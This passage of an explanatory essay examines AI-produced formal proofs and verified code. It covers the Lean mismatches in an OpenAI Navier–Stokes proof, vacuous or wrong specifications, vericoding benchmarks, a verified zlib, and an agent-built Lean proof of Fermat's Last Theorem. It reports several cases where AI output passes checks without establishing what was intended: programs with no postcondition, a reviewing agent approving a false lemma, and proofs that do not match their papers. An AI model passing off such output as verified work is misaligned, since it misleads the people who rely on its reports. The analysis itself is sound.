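The sum of these terms over all pairs k is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. With three, the exponent would be −2 and the sum would be infinite. The Lean proof needs five because it uses a general lemma in which the terms shrink like the fourth power.

This mismatch gives little reason to doubt the paper, because a reader who accepts the bound on the divisor can confirm the four-derivative estimate in a few lines. Lean also accepted the final theorem, so the formal proof does not need the stronger estimate.

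The Lean proof departs further from the paper in the other main example, a bound on a term involving pressure. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean code instead uses an easier fact about the same operators that requires an extra derivative, and its bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound lacks. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. A referee would have to check the paper's version of this step separately.

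ChatGPT reported each mismatch in about three minutes. The prompts told it which passage to examine and that the researchers suspected a mistranslation, so this does not show that it would have found the problems without those hints. It suggests that AI can help people look for mismatches, though Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but they claim that it does not confirm OpenAI's paper, which therefore needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper's written proof is wrong. They also expect to find substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's Euler proof but have not examined it carefully.

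According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, which is consistent with the criticism. OpenAI had said its code formalises the "results" in its papers, which need not mean it uses the same arguments. But if there are two proofs, Lean has not checked the one people are reading.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they informally summarise as saying that faithful AI translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their comparison starts from the Halting problem, which is to decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. No method can do this.

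The theorem generalises the textbook example. A computer can list all polynomials p(n, x₁, …, x₉) with whole-number coefficients. For each one, let m be the least n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉. If no such n exists, m is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the definition. An AI that always responds correctly would therefore have to determine, for every such polynomial, whether m exists.

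For any program there is a polynomial of this kind whose equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that solved the Halting problem would not be enough to decide whether m exists. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program stops on every input, the testing would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device works either, and they construct more complicated definitions for which even stronger devices fail.

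The theorem is about a translator that must handle every definition in an infinite family, always respond and never be wrong. But checking one paper involves only finitely many definitions, and the paper's author usually has a reason to think that the objects in them exist. For x + y = n, one line settled whether the object exists. A translator may also respond that it cannot tell, or state the existence of m as an explicit assumption that somebody still has to prove. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy translator must sometimes answer that it does not know.

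Similarly, no method can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, yet AI systems have proved famous conjectures. The theorem about translation therefore does not imply that a given paper has no faithful translation or that nobody could recognise one. Anyone who knows the notation can see that Lemma 8.6 has a 4 in the paper and a 5 in the code. The theorem does rule out a product that translates everything faithfully. The more practical warning is that Lean can accept an unfaithful translation, which the cubic shows without any theorem.

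Authors can also go beyond the final theorem, without matching every step, by proving every numbered lemma in Lean exactly as the paper states it. All the lemmas are then true, even if the written argument for one of them is faulty. OpenAI's code does not do this. Another option is to have an AI turn the accepted Lean proof back into prose. Somebody would have to check that translation, as Bastounis and colleagues object, but it would start from a correct proof, so any errors would come from describing it.

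### What people still have to be able to do

Comparator needs a statement that someone has written and others have read carefully. For a new theory, someone has to know the subject well enough to notice that a definition is too weak, and know Lean well enough to notice that a function returns 0 where the mathematical function is undefined. People checking a proof also need to know the weak points of their tools. Kumar's false proof would have failed on an up-to-date copy of nanoda.

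*Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval* (De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues, 2026), a case study by a group of mathematicians who work in analysis, suggests that experience of writing formal proofs by hand is still valuable when LLMs are used. One member of the group had spent about a month in late 2025 formalising a classical theorem without AI. When the group began to formalise its own research with LLMs in March 2026, it found people with that kind of experience essential. This is the experience of one enthusiastic group, and formalisation tools have improved a great deal since then.

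The group's work also shows that a difference between the written and the formal proof can be useful if the authors understand it. One of the group's proofs was extremely difficult to formalise, so the mathematicians worked with LLMs to find a simpler one. The new proof was more elementary, though perhaps less illuminating, and they published both. On another problem, GPT-5.4 proposed a strategy but made mostly incorrect attempts to carry it out. The mathematicians knew the problem well enough to see that the strategy was sound, and they had a Lean-checked solution in less than 72 hours.

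Mathematicians often make this kind of judgement before they check any details. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call it the "smell" of a proof. A good proof has a clear strategy that shows where the difficulty lies and how the argument overcomes it, so a local error is more likely to be repairable. The test is less reliable for AI-written proofs, which can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes. Readers therefore have to judge the strategy itself, not the quality of the writing. An analyst who knows why the series in Lemma 8.6 converges can tell that the missing derivative is a technicality, while someone who can only compare the two formulas sees that a 4 has become a 5 and cannot tell whether it matters.

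## Does a verified program still need people who understand it?

When an AI proves that a program is correct, the specification plays the role of the theorem, and somebody has to judge whether it describes what users need. Unlike theorems, programs also need maintenance. Payroll software has to change whenever the tax rules do, and whoever changes it has to know what else depends on the old rule.

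### Proving that a program is correct

A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. A proof of correctness shows that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust code, programmers write both conditions next to the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. If the solver can't find one, the programmers add hints. Lean users state as a theorem that the code meets its specification, and a person or an AI then proves it.

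Many of the hints concern loops, which can repeat any number of times. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, work through a function that reverses the digits of a number. It keeps two values, the digits it has yet to move (cur) and the digits it has already moved (res). For 472, the pair (cur, res) starts as (472, 0) and becomes (47, 2), then (4, 27), then (0, 274). Let rev(cur, res) be the result of moving all the remaining digits of cur, last digit first, to the end of res. Then

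$$\mathrm{rev}(472,0)=\mathrm{rev}(47,2)=\mathrm{rev}(4,27)=\mathrm{rev}(0,274)=274 .$$

A loop invariant is a property that stays true through every pass of a loop. Here the invariant is that rev(cur, res) equals the right answer. It holds at the start because the specification defines the right answer that way. Each pass moves one digit, which leaves rev(cur, res) unchanged. At the end cur is 0, so no digits remain and res must be the answer. The argument doesn't depend on 472, so it covers every number. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the published proof and finished its own proof in about two minutes.

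The function could pass tests on 472, 0 and 35 and still have a serious fault. Its output has to fit in 32 bits, so it cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, but 1,999,999,999 reversed is 9,999,999,991. The specification requires the function to return 0 when the reversed number doesn't fit, and the proof has to cover these cases because the precondition allows these inputs. A computer could run this function on all 4.3 billion inputs, but a function that takes two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of inputs, too many to try.

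Writing this kind of proof by hand took an enormous amount of labour. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. That included building some of the tools, but designing and writing the program had taken only about two person-years. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues say in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) that this extra labour is why people have verified only a tiny fraction of software.

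### What a sorting specification leaves open

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. Lean accepts the proof:

```lean
def badSort (l : List Int) : List Int := []

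theorem badSort_in_order (l : List Int) :
    (badSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The expression `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each entry is at most as large as every later one.

The output also has to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing as many times as before. Requiring only that it contain the same values would allow a function to turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. For whole numbers, only one output is both sorted and a rearrangement of the input, so any function that meets both conditions returns the right list.

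A program verified to sort a list correctly may still take a very long time to do it. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds one in order meets the specification, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion a second it could run for 77 years. Anyone who cares about speed has to specify that too, or choose a fast method such as heapsort, which the agents in *WybeCoder* (2026) verified.

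If a shop wants its orders sorted by date so that the oldest ship first, but the specification compares customers' names, an AI can write a program that sorts by name and prove it correct. Nothing in the proof would reveal the mistake, but a person who knows how the warehouse works would notice it immediately. Even a specification that compares dates leaves open how to arrange two orders from the same day.

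### How well LLM systems write verified code

Bursuc and colleagues call it "vericoding" when an LLM writes both a program and its proof from a formal specification. In 2025 they tested nine models on thousands of these tasks. Counting a task as solved if any model solved it, the success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Results on three benchmarks have improved quickly since they were first reported.

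| Benchmark | What the AI receives | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Code and specification | 68% (Claude 3 Opus, June 2024) | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| CLEVER | A description in English | 1 of 161 problems | Up to 59 of 161 (agents, 2026) |
| VeriContest | Code and specification | 13.95% (GPT-5.5, one attempt) | All 1,007 problems (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

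VeriContest consists of programming-contest problems in Rust. For the result in the last row, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours for $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes per proof. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, then proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus longest, even at its lowest effort setting.

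The jump from 14% to 100% has several causes. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a Verus proof, while the agents worked in Lean, could test drafts as often as they liked and could submit up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues also work for Asymptotic, the company that built the tool. However, agents could not alter the code or the theorem, and the researchers rechecked every proof from a clean copy. The main limit on the result is that contest solutions are short programs. *P³* (2026) has begun to test agents on whole libraries from real software projects.

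Success rates are much lower when the AI also has to write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) gave their own system the English descriptions of 687 VeriContest problems. Only 7.8% of its attempts succeeded from start to finish, although the system used an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Wrong and empty specifications

Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes each program in Dafny and then converts it to Python. On the HumanEval problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had only checked other properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The model was copying the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either. Someone who knew only that 99% of the programs had passed verification would badly misjudge what Dafny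 had proved.

A postcondition can also be far too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this postcondition, even though the correct result for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

Their own system requires each program's postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. A failure could also come from a fault in the tools or the tests, so these figures only approximate how often the specification was wrong. The researchers had no incentive to exaggerate these failure rates, which reflect badly on their own system.

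People write bad specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents audit the 161 human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark. They found 80 that were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Another 13 problems had ambiguous English descriptions. CLEVER accepts a model's specification only if somebody can prove it equivalent to the human one, so a correct specification could be marked wrong. On the problems without these faults, the best agents succeeded up to 96% of the time.

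A bad specification is easy to miss because it looks like a good one. One HumanEval task is to sort only every third entry of a list, starting with the first. The correct output for [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2] is [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5]. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies this with three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other entries stay where they are, and every third entry is in order. Without the rearrangement condition, [0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0] would also satisfy the specification.

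Yang and colleagues tested whether specifications written by models accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The best model's specifications passed for only 28% of the problems. That figure understates their quality, because the test relied on an LLM to prove that each specification accepts the right answers, and the proofs were often too hard for it. Only 30% of specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed that part of the test. The models tested also date from late 2025 or earlier.

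According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models produced far more verifiable specifications when they saw the code than when they saw the English requirement and the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output). For one group of complex programs, only 5 of 663 specifications written from the requirement passed verification. But a specification written from the code can record a bug as intended behaviour. If a sorting function wrongly drops duplicates, a model that reads the code may specify that the output has no duplicates, and the proof will succeed.

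One defence against a wrong specification is to test it with examples of right and wrong output. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a study of 110 programs, some passed verification with weak postconditions until tests exposed the gaps. Such tests would catch a specification that accepts an empty list as a sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. Like ordinary tests, they depend on someone thinking of the right example, a weakness that verification was supposed to remove. But the examples now need to cover the ways the specification could be wrong, and a specification is often much simpler than the code.

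### Verified software in use

Early in 2026, Claude agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about it. De Moura describes the experiment in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x))=x .$$

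The equation covers every such file, far more than tests could. But it would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, just as returning the empty list meets the weak sorting specification. The equation does not guarantee that the compressed file is smaller, or that other programs can read it. The agents checked some of this by running zlib's existing tests on the Lean version.

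kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the result. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had it attack the program with over 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. That part trusted the file size written in the archive, so a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory. Claude also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that all Lean programs depend on.

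Researchers had seen the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy's team verified by hand. In 2011, testing found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. In both programs, the proofs have worked very well for the parts they cover. A user who hears only that a program is "verified" cannot tell which parts those are.

### Programming as building a theory

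The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program's text is a by-product. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it serves, justify why each part of the program is the way it is, and see how to fit a new requirement into the existing design. Having such a theory is close to understanding a proof.

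Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the first, but it kept proposing patches that ignored what the design already offered and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone, and that when the team that holds the theory breaks up, the program is in effect dead, even if it still runs.

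Agents are a hard test of this claim because they start from text. In *LLMs are not calculators* (2025), Daniel Jackson, who teaches software design at MIT, explains that an LLM has no memory of earlier exchanges unless the software includes them in its next input. An agent that opens a project in a new session is therefore in the position of Naur's second group. It has the code and whatever notes people have left, but no memory of why the program was designed that way.

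Naur's claim that a theory cannot be rebuilt from text nevertheless looks too strong, at least when a test suite or a specification already defines the right behaviour. Agents have translated the whole of Bun, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not revert a larger share of changes as human review declined.

The damage in Naur's example was different, however. His second group's patches might have passed every test, but they would have made later changes harder. Something similar happened in Jackson's course in autumn 2025. The staff warned students against highly automated tools such as Cursor, but almost 80% seem to have used them anyway. Cursor added details of the students' particular assignments to the course's general-purpose framework, which broke its design, and the students apparently did not notice. They were beginners using 2025 tools, so the case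 shows how such damage can happen but not how common it is among professionals.

A fair test of Naur's argument would give the same series of changes to the people who built a program and to agents that have only its text. It would then compare how much work each needs to make the tenth or twentieth change, after any damage to the design has had time to accumulate. None of the benchmarks above measure this, since each task begins with a fresh program.

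### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, applies Naur's idea to AI in a 2026 post on cognitive debt. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt also makes later changes harder, but it builds up in the developers' minds. Even if an agent writes clear code, the team may no longer know what the program is supposed to do or how to change it safely.

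Her main case is a student team building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The case illustrates the idea, but it is one team, and she does not report how much of its code an AI wrote. A team can also lose track of its design without AI, particularly if it is inexperienced and in a hurry.

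Storey's warning signs of cognitive debt include developers hesitating to change the code, depending on one or two people who know how it works, or starting to treat the system as a black box. Her suggested remedies include having at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before release, recording the reasons for changes, and meeting regularly to rebuild the team's shared picture of the system. These are reasonable, but she acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure cognitive debt or which practices reduce it. The first remedy would also use up much of the time that agents save. In a follow-up, she suggests that shared understanding may become the main limit on a team's performance as AI makes the technical work easier.

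### Can specifications carry the knowledge?

De Moura proposes to move the knowledge out of people's heads. He expects that AI will take over coding and that specification will become the central work of engineering. Writing a precise specification forces people to work out what a system must do and what could go wrong. When a specification is hard to write, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct instead. For sorting, this program could repeatedly remove the smallest remaining number and add it to the output. An AI would then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same output.

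Failed proofs can also teach people something about their own requirements. Jackson describes a phone book with actions to add and remove numbers, and asks whether adding a number and then removing it always leaves the phone book as it was. It doesn't if the number was already there, because adding it changes nothing and removing it deletes the original entry. GPT-5.1 missed this case in one answer to Jackson's question. In another, it included the case, but only after listing conditions that it wrongly presented as sufficient. Anyone who tried to prove the claim formally would get stuck on that case and have to decide what the phone book should do.

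De Moura leads the development of Lean, so he has a stake in this future, but the digit-reversal example supports his argument. Its specification defines the right answer with a second program about as long as the code. That program uses numbers of unlimited size, so a reader does not have to think about 32-bit limits on every line. If a team later wants a faster version, an agent can rewrite the whole function, and the team can rely on the proof without reading the new code.

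A specification captures only part of what Naur called the theory of a program. It can record what the program must do, and a loop invariant can show why a piece of code works, but only to people who read the proof. The specification does not usually record why anyone wanted the behaviour. De Moura accepts that a specification for a medical device or a voting system also encodes values, so someone has to decide what counts as correct. He argues that a public specification at least lets outsiders examine that decision.

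The reasons matter most when the requirement changes. Suppose a faulty checkout page sometimes records the same order twice, and the shop with the sorted orders asks for the copies to be removed from the list. An agent can do this only if somebody first removes the condition that the output is a rearrangement of the input. If that condition was there only to rule out sorting functions that lose data, the team can safely replace it with a condition that every distinct order appears once. But the accounting department may use the same list to match orders with payments, and need to see both copies so that it can refund one. The agent can prove either version correct, but the team needs someone who knows what the list is for to choose between them.

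## Does anyone understand the mathematics that machines have proved?

A sorting function is useful even if nobody understands it, as long as it sorts correctly. Few people need a theorem in that way. Engineers used the Navier–Stokes equations every day before OpenAI's agents proved that the equations can break down, and they still use them. Mathematicians hoped to gain insight from a proof. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper grasp of the equations would probably yield new tools for studying complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence and of the lift on an aircraft. A correct proof provides none of this if people cannot learn from it.

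### What a proof is for

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues have read its proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the theorem in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They predicted that proofs about programs would be too long and dull for anyone to read, so nobody would have much reason to believe them.

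Their prediction about trust has held up poorly, because a kernel can now check a proof that nobody wants to read. But colleagues who discuss a proof also spread its ideas and sometimes improve it. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles worked on the gap for about a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. Anthropic recounts that he was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had dropped earlier would repair the proof.

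The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that what mathematicians produce is human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are a means to it. He based this partly on his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. They thought he was solving its remaining problems, and his papers were hard for them to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining the background and his way of thinking, and many people took up the subject.

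### Proofs that people accepted without grasping them whole

Mathematicians had a version of this argument long before LLMs. The four-colour theorem says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions and had a computer check them, which nobody could do by hand. Thurston thought that few people in the controversy that followed seriously doubted the theorem. In his view, they wanted to understand why it was true, and a computer's check of every case did not help them.

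Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture raised the same difficulty, and people eventually formalised both proofs. Mathematicians also adjusted their standards. Klowden and Tao describe how people writing such proofs learned to publish code that others can run, confine the computation to a few clearly stated lemmas, and add simple checks on the output. They see this as bringing mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where a well-run experiment counts as evidence alongside an argument.

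These precedents only partly support accepting AI-written proofs. Appel, Haken and Hales could not follow every case themselves, but they had designed the reduction to those cases and could explain it. When an AI also finds the strategy, there may be no one who can explain it.

People have sometimes learned something new by formalising a proof. In December 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He considered it one of his most important results but was not completely sure of the proof. The project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, took about eighteen months, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a paper about a platform for formalising mathematics.

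After six months, when the volunteers had formalised the part of the proof that worried him, Scholze wrote that he finally saw why his argument worked. He had not understood why it had to leave the real numbers for a more arithmetic setting. To prove a well-known lemma, the volunteers had to formalise some convex geometry (the study of shapes without dents), and from this he saw that the key step turned a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers. Johan Commelin, who led the formalisation, also found a simpler substitute for one of the main tools. People did this work by hand, and Scholze's insight came from a routine part of it.

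### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026 Claude agents carried out a much larger formalisation, with very little human involvement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People can follow the outline of Wiles's argument without knowing the details. It is enough to rule out n = 4 and odd primes, since every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. So suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a suitable prime p, and consider the curve

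$$y^2=x\,(x-a^p)\,(x+b^p).$$

The right side is zero at x = 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. The distances between these points are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ. All three are perfect p-th powers, which is very unusual for a curve of this kind. Wiles, partly with Taylor, proved that every curve in a large family that includes this one corresponds to a modular form, a function with many symmetries. Earlier theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet show that this curve would then also correspond to a form with so much symmetry that no such form exists. So a, b and c cannot exist.

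The Lean proof follows a simplified version of this argument that Darmon, Diamond and Taylor published in 1995. It covers primes from 17 upwards, and an earlier Lean proof by other mathematicians covers the smaller ones.

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, agents made some early progress but lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab built with Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

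Each statement in the tree is a separate task. An agent proves it by assuming simpler statements below it, and other agents can work on those at the same time. Because the tree records what is proved and what is still open, no agent has to remember the whole project. The platform also stores a plain-language description of each statement so agents can find and reuse results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a report on the run, adds that before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma. Before any agent tried to prove it, another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

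People set priorities, with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The run began on 7 August, and the last open statement closed on 17 August. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and more than 13 million lines, over five times as many lines as mathlib.

Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements directly below it, so it can miss circular reasoning. If one proof assumed B to reach A, and another assumed A to reach B, both would pass but neither statement would be established. To rule this out, Anthropic's team recompiled every proof outside the platform, then built the whole tree as one Lean project. The project depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and also derives mathlib's own version of the theorem. It passed both comparator and nanoda, although nanoda ran with small patches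 to make it faster. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads the human effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator himself.

### What the Fermat proof taught mathematicians

In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard congratulates Anthropic but writes that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He had already been 99.9% sure the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the Lean version follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing to it.

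Buzzard was excited because, if agents can formalise thousands of pages in eleven days, they could soon check new research as people write it. They could also find gaps in older papers, including places where authors assume a result because it is "known to the experts". He suspects that some of the literature in his own field has such gaps.

He still has work to do under his five-year, £1 million grant, because he promised more than a proof. He is adding basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib, and he is to produce an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to write one. The two projects have the same final theorem but differ in most other respects.

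| | Anthropic's proof | Imperial College project |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days in August 2026 | October 2024 to September 2029 |
| Route | Wiles's argument, as simplified in 1995 | A modern argument, planned largely by Taylor |
| Results it takes for granted | None | For now, deep results known by the late 1980s |
| Strength of the intermediate theorems | The special cases that this proof needs | General versions that others can reuse |
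| Main purpose | A complete proof that Lean accepts | A library that people can read and maintain |

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the two, and Claude described its own proof as "not readable as mathematics". The company had removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. More than 900 files exceed mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two files in mathlib itself. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. These figures come from the company's own model, but they are unflattering, and anyone can check them against the public code. Someone who read one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need over seven years to read the 10.5 million lines that are not generated boilerplate.

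One episode from the run shows that an accepted proof can leave its main idea unclear. Hours after the agents had finished the part based on Mazur's work, a human reviewer remarked that it did not use the argument people usually cite. A Claude agent checked the completed statements and concluded that the reviewer was right, and that the proof followed a 1977 paper rather than a better-known one from 1978. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in the excerpts it published, so this conclusion is only the agent's. But it took a knowledgeable reader to raise the question, after Lean had accepted every step.

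Jiang and colleagues distinguish between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and independently reconstructing its argument. Buzzard rebuilt the Fermat proof when he compiled it. Number theorists can also reconstruct the argument, because they have had more than thirty years to absorb Wiles's proof. The Lean version turned out to be unreadable, but nothing was lost because people already understood the theorem. The Navier–Stokes result, however, was proved before people understood it.

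### Reading the new proofs

Two weeks after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at the University of Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper was "not written for humans". It does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or show how one idea leads to the next. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting.

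Buckmaster called the paper terribly written, though he was OpenAI's rival on this problem and so not a neutral judge. He also criticized the paper that he and Alpöge had produced with a great deal of AI help, saying that they had rushed it out and that he was not yet happy with it. But he said its introduction at least contained all the key ideas, which gives a specialist somewhere to begin.

Both complaints concern material that a proof assistant does not check. Klowden and Tao describe it as a penumbra around the deductive core of a proof: why the argument works, what motivates it, whether it extends to other settings, and how someone could rebuild it from basic principles. People tend to supply this as they write a proof. An AI trained only for formal correctness could produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but yield little insight. Their example is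 AlphaProof's contest solutions, which Lean verified even though they contained redundant and inexplicable steps. Klowden and Tao wrote before the September results and still considered deep conjectures beyond the reach of an autonomous AI, but their description fits the complaint about the Navier–Stokes paper quite closely.

Far less is known about how well readers understood OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts. Some contained elementary errors, and Dongryul Kim did not know whether anyone understood the proof that had simplified his work. But these are early reports on long technical papers, and specialists often need years to absorb a hard proof by a human author, so we can't conclude from the reports that the manuscripts contain no ideas worth learning.

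An earlier result on the zeta function had a better reception because people had prepared it for readers. Before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could prove that at least 41.6% of the function's zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study Claude's paper and write a concise informal note for experts, and two outside specialists examined the paper at short notice. Companies can therefore arrange for someone to understand a result before they publish it, but this one result took a handful of people, and OpenAI released 372 on one day.

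### What mathematicians have asked for

In September 2025, mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met at a workshop in Leiden to discuss how automation would affect mathematics. The organisers, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), report in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that participants disagreed strongly. Some looked forward to leaving tedious proof-writing to computers, while others suspected that the tedious work included an essential part of the craft. The Liquid Tensor Experiment gives the second group some support, because Scholze found his explanation while others were formalising a standard lemma.

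The organisers do agree that mathematicians' own values, rather than the commercial interests of developers, should guide which tools the field adopts. They also want universities to teach students to pose problems, communicate ideas and criticise arguments, in case computers take over well-defined tasks. They ask what will then count as a discovery, a formal proof, a good conjecture or an argument that explains something, but do not claim to know.

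The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics followed on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and around 3,000 people had signed it when de Dios Pont and colleagues described it. By their account, the declaration accepts that AI may change many parts of the job but holds that it should not alter the profession's core values, including correctness, attribution, independent verification and human understanding. They say that they benefited from following these principles themselves.

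On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians, according to NPR. Maynard, who signed it, said the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together. He said the goal had always been both to answer the question and to gain "the human understanding behind it". Tao made a similar point in his October lecture when he compared open problems to lighthouses.

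None of these documents can bind a company. OpenAI appointed its mathematical advisory group ten days after the medallists' statement, and one of the signatories, Martin Hairer, joined it. But the company said the group would help to review and share results and would not advise on how fast OpenAI pursues new ones. Better papers would answer Gómez-Serrano's complaint but not Tao's, because an AI that solves a problem early can end the exploration however well the paper explains the solution.

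### When formalising with AI helped

De Dios Pont and colleagues give the most detailed positive account. They wanted a counterexample in time-frequency analysis, which studies how the frequencies in a signal change over time, and suspected that it required ideas from topology, a field in which they are not experts. GPT-5.4 helped them find one, and checking it in Lean assured them that it was right. Their first formal statement of the result was so complicated that probably only a Lean expert could have read it. While working to simplify it, they discovered new examples and connections that they expect to publish separately.

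Three members of the group also say they learned how their field fits together by building a Lean library for it with heavy use of LLMs. They had known the technical details for years. To organise the library, they had to decide which results depend on which others and how general each definition should be.

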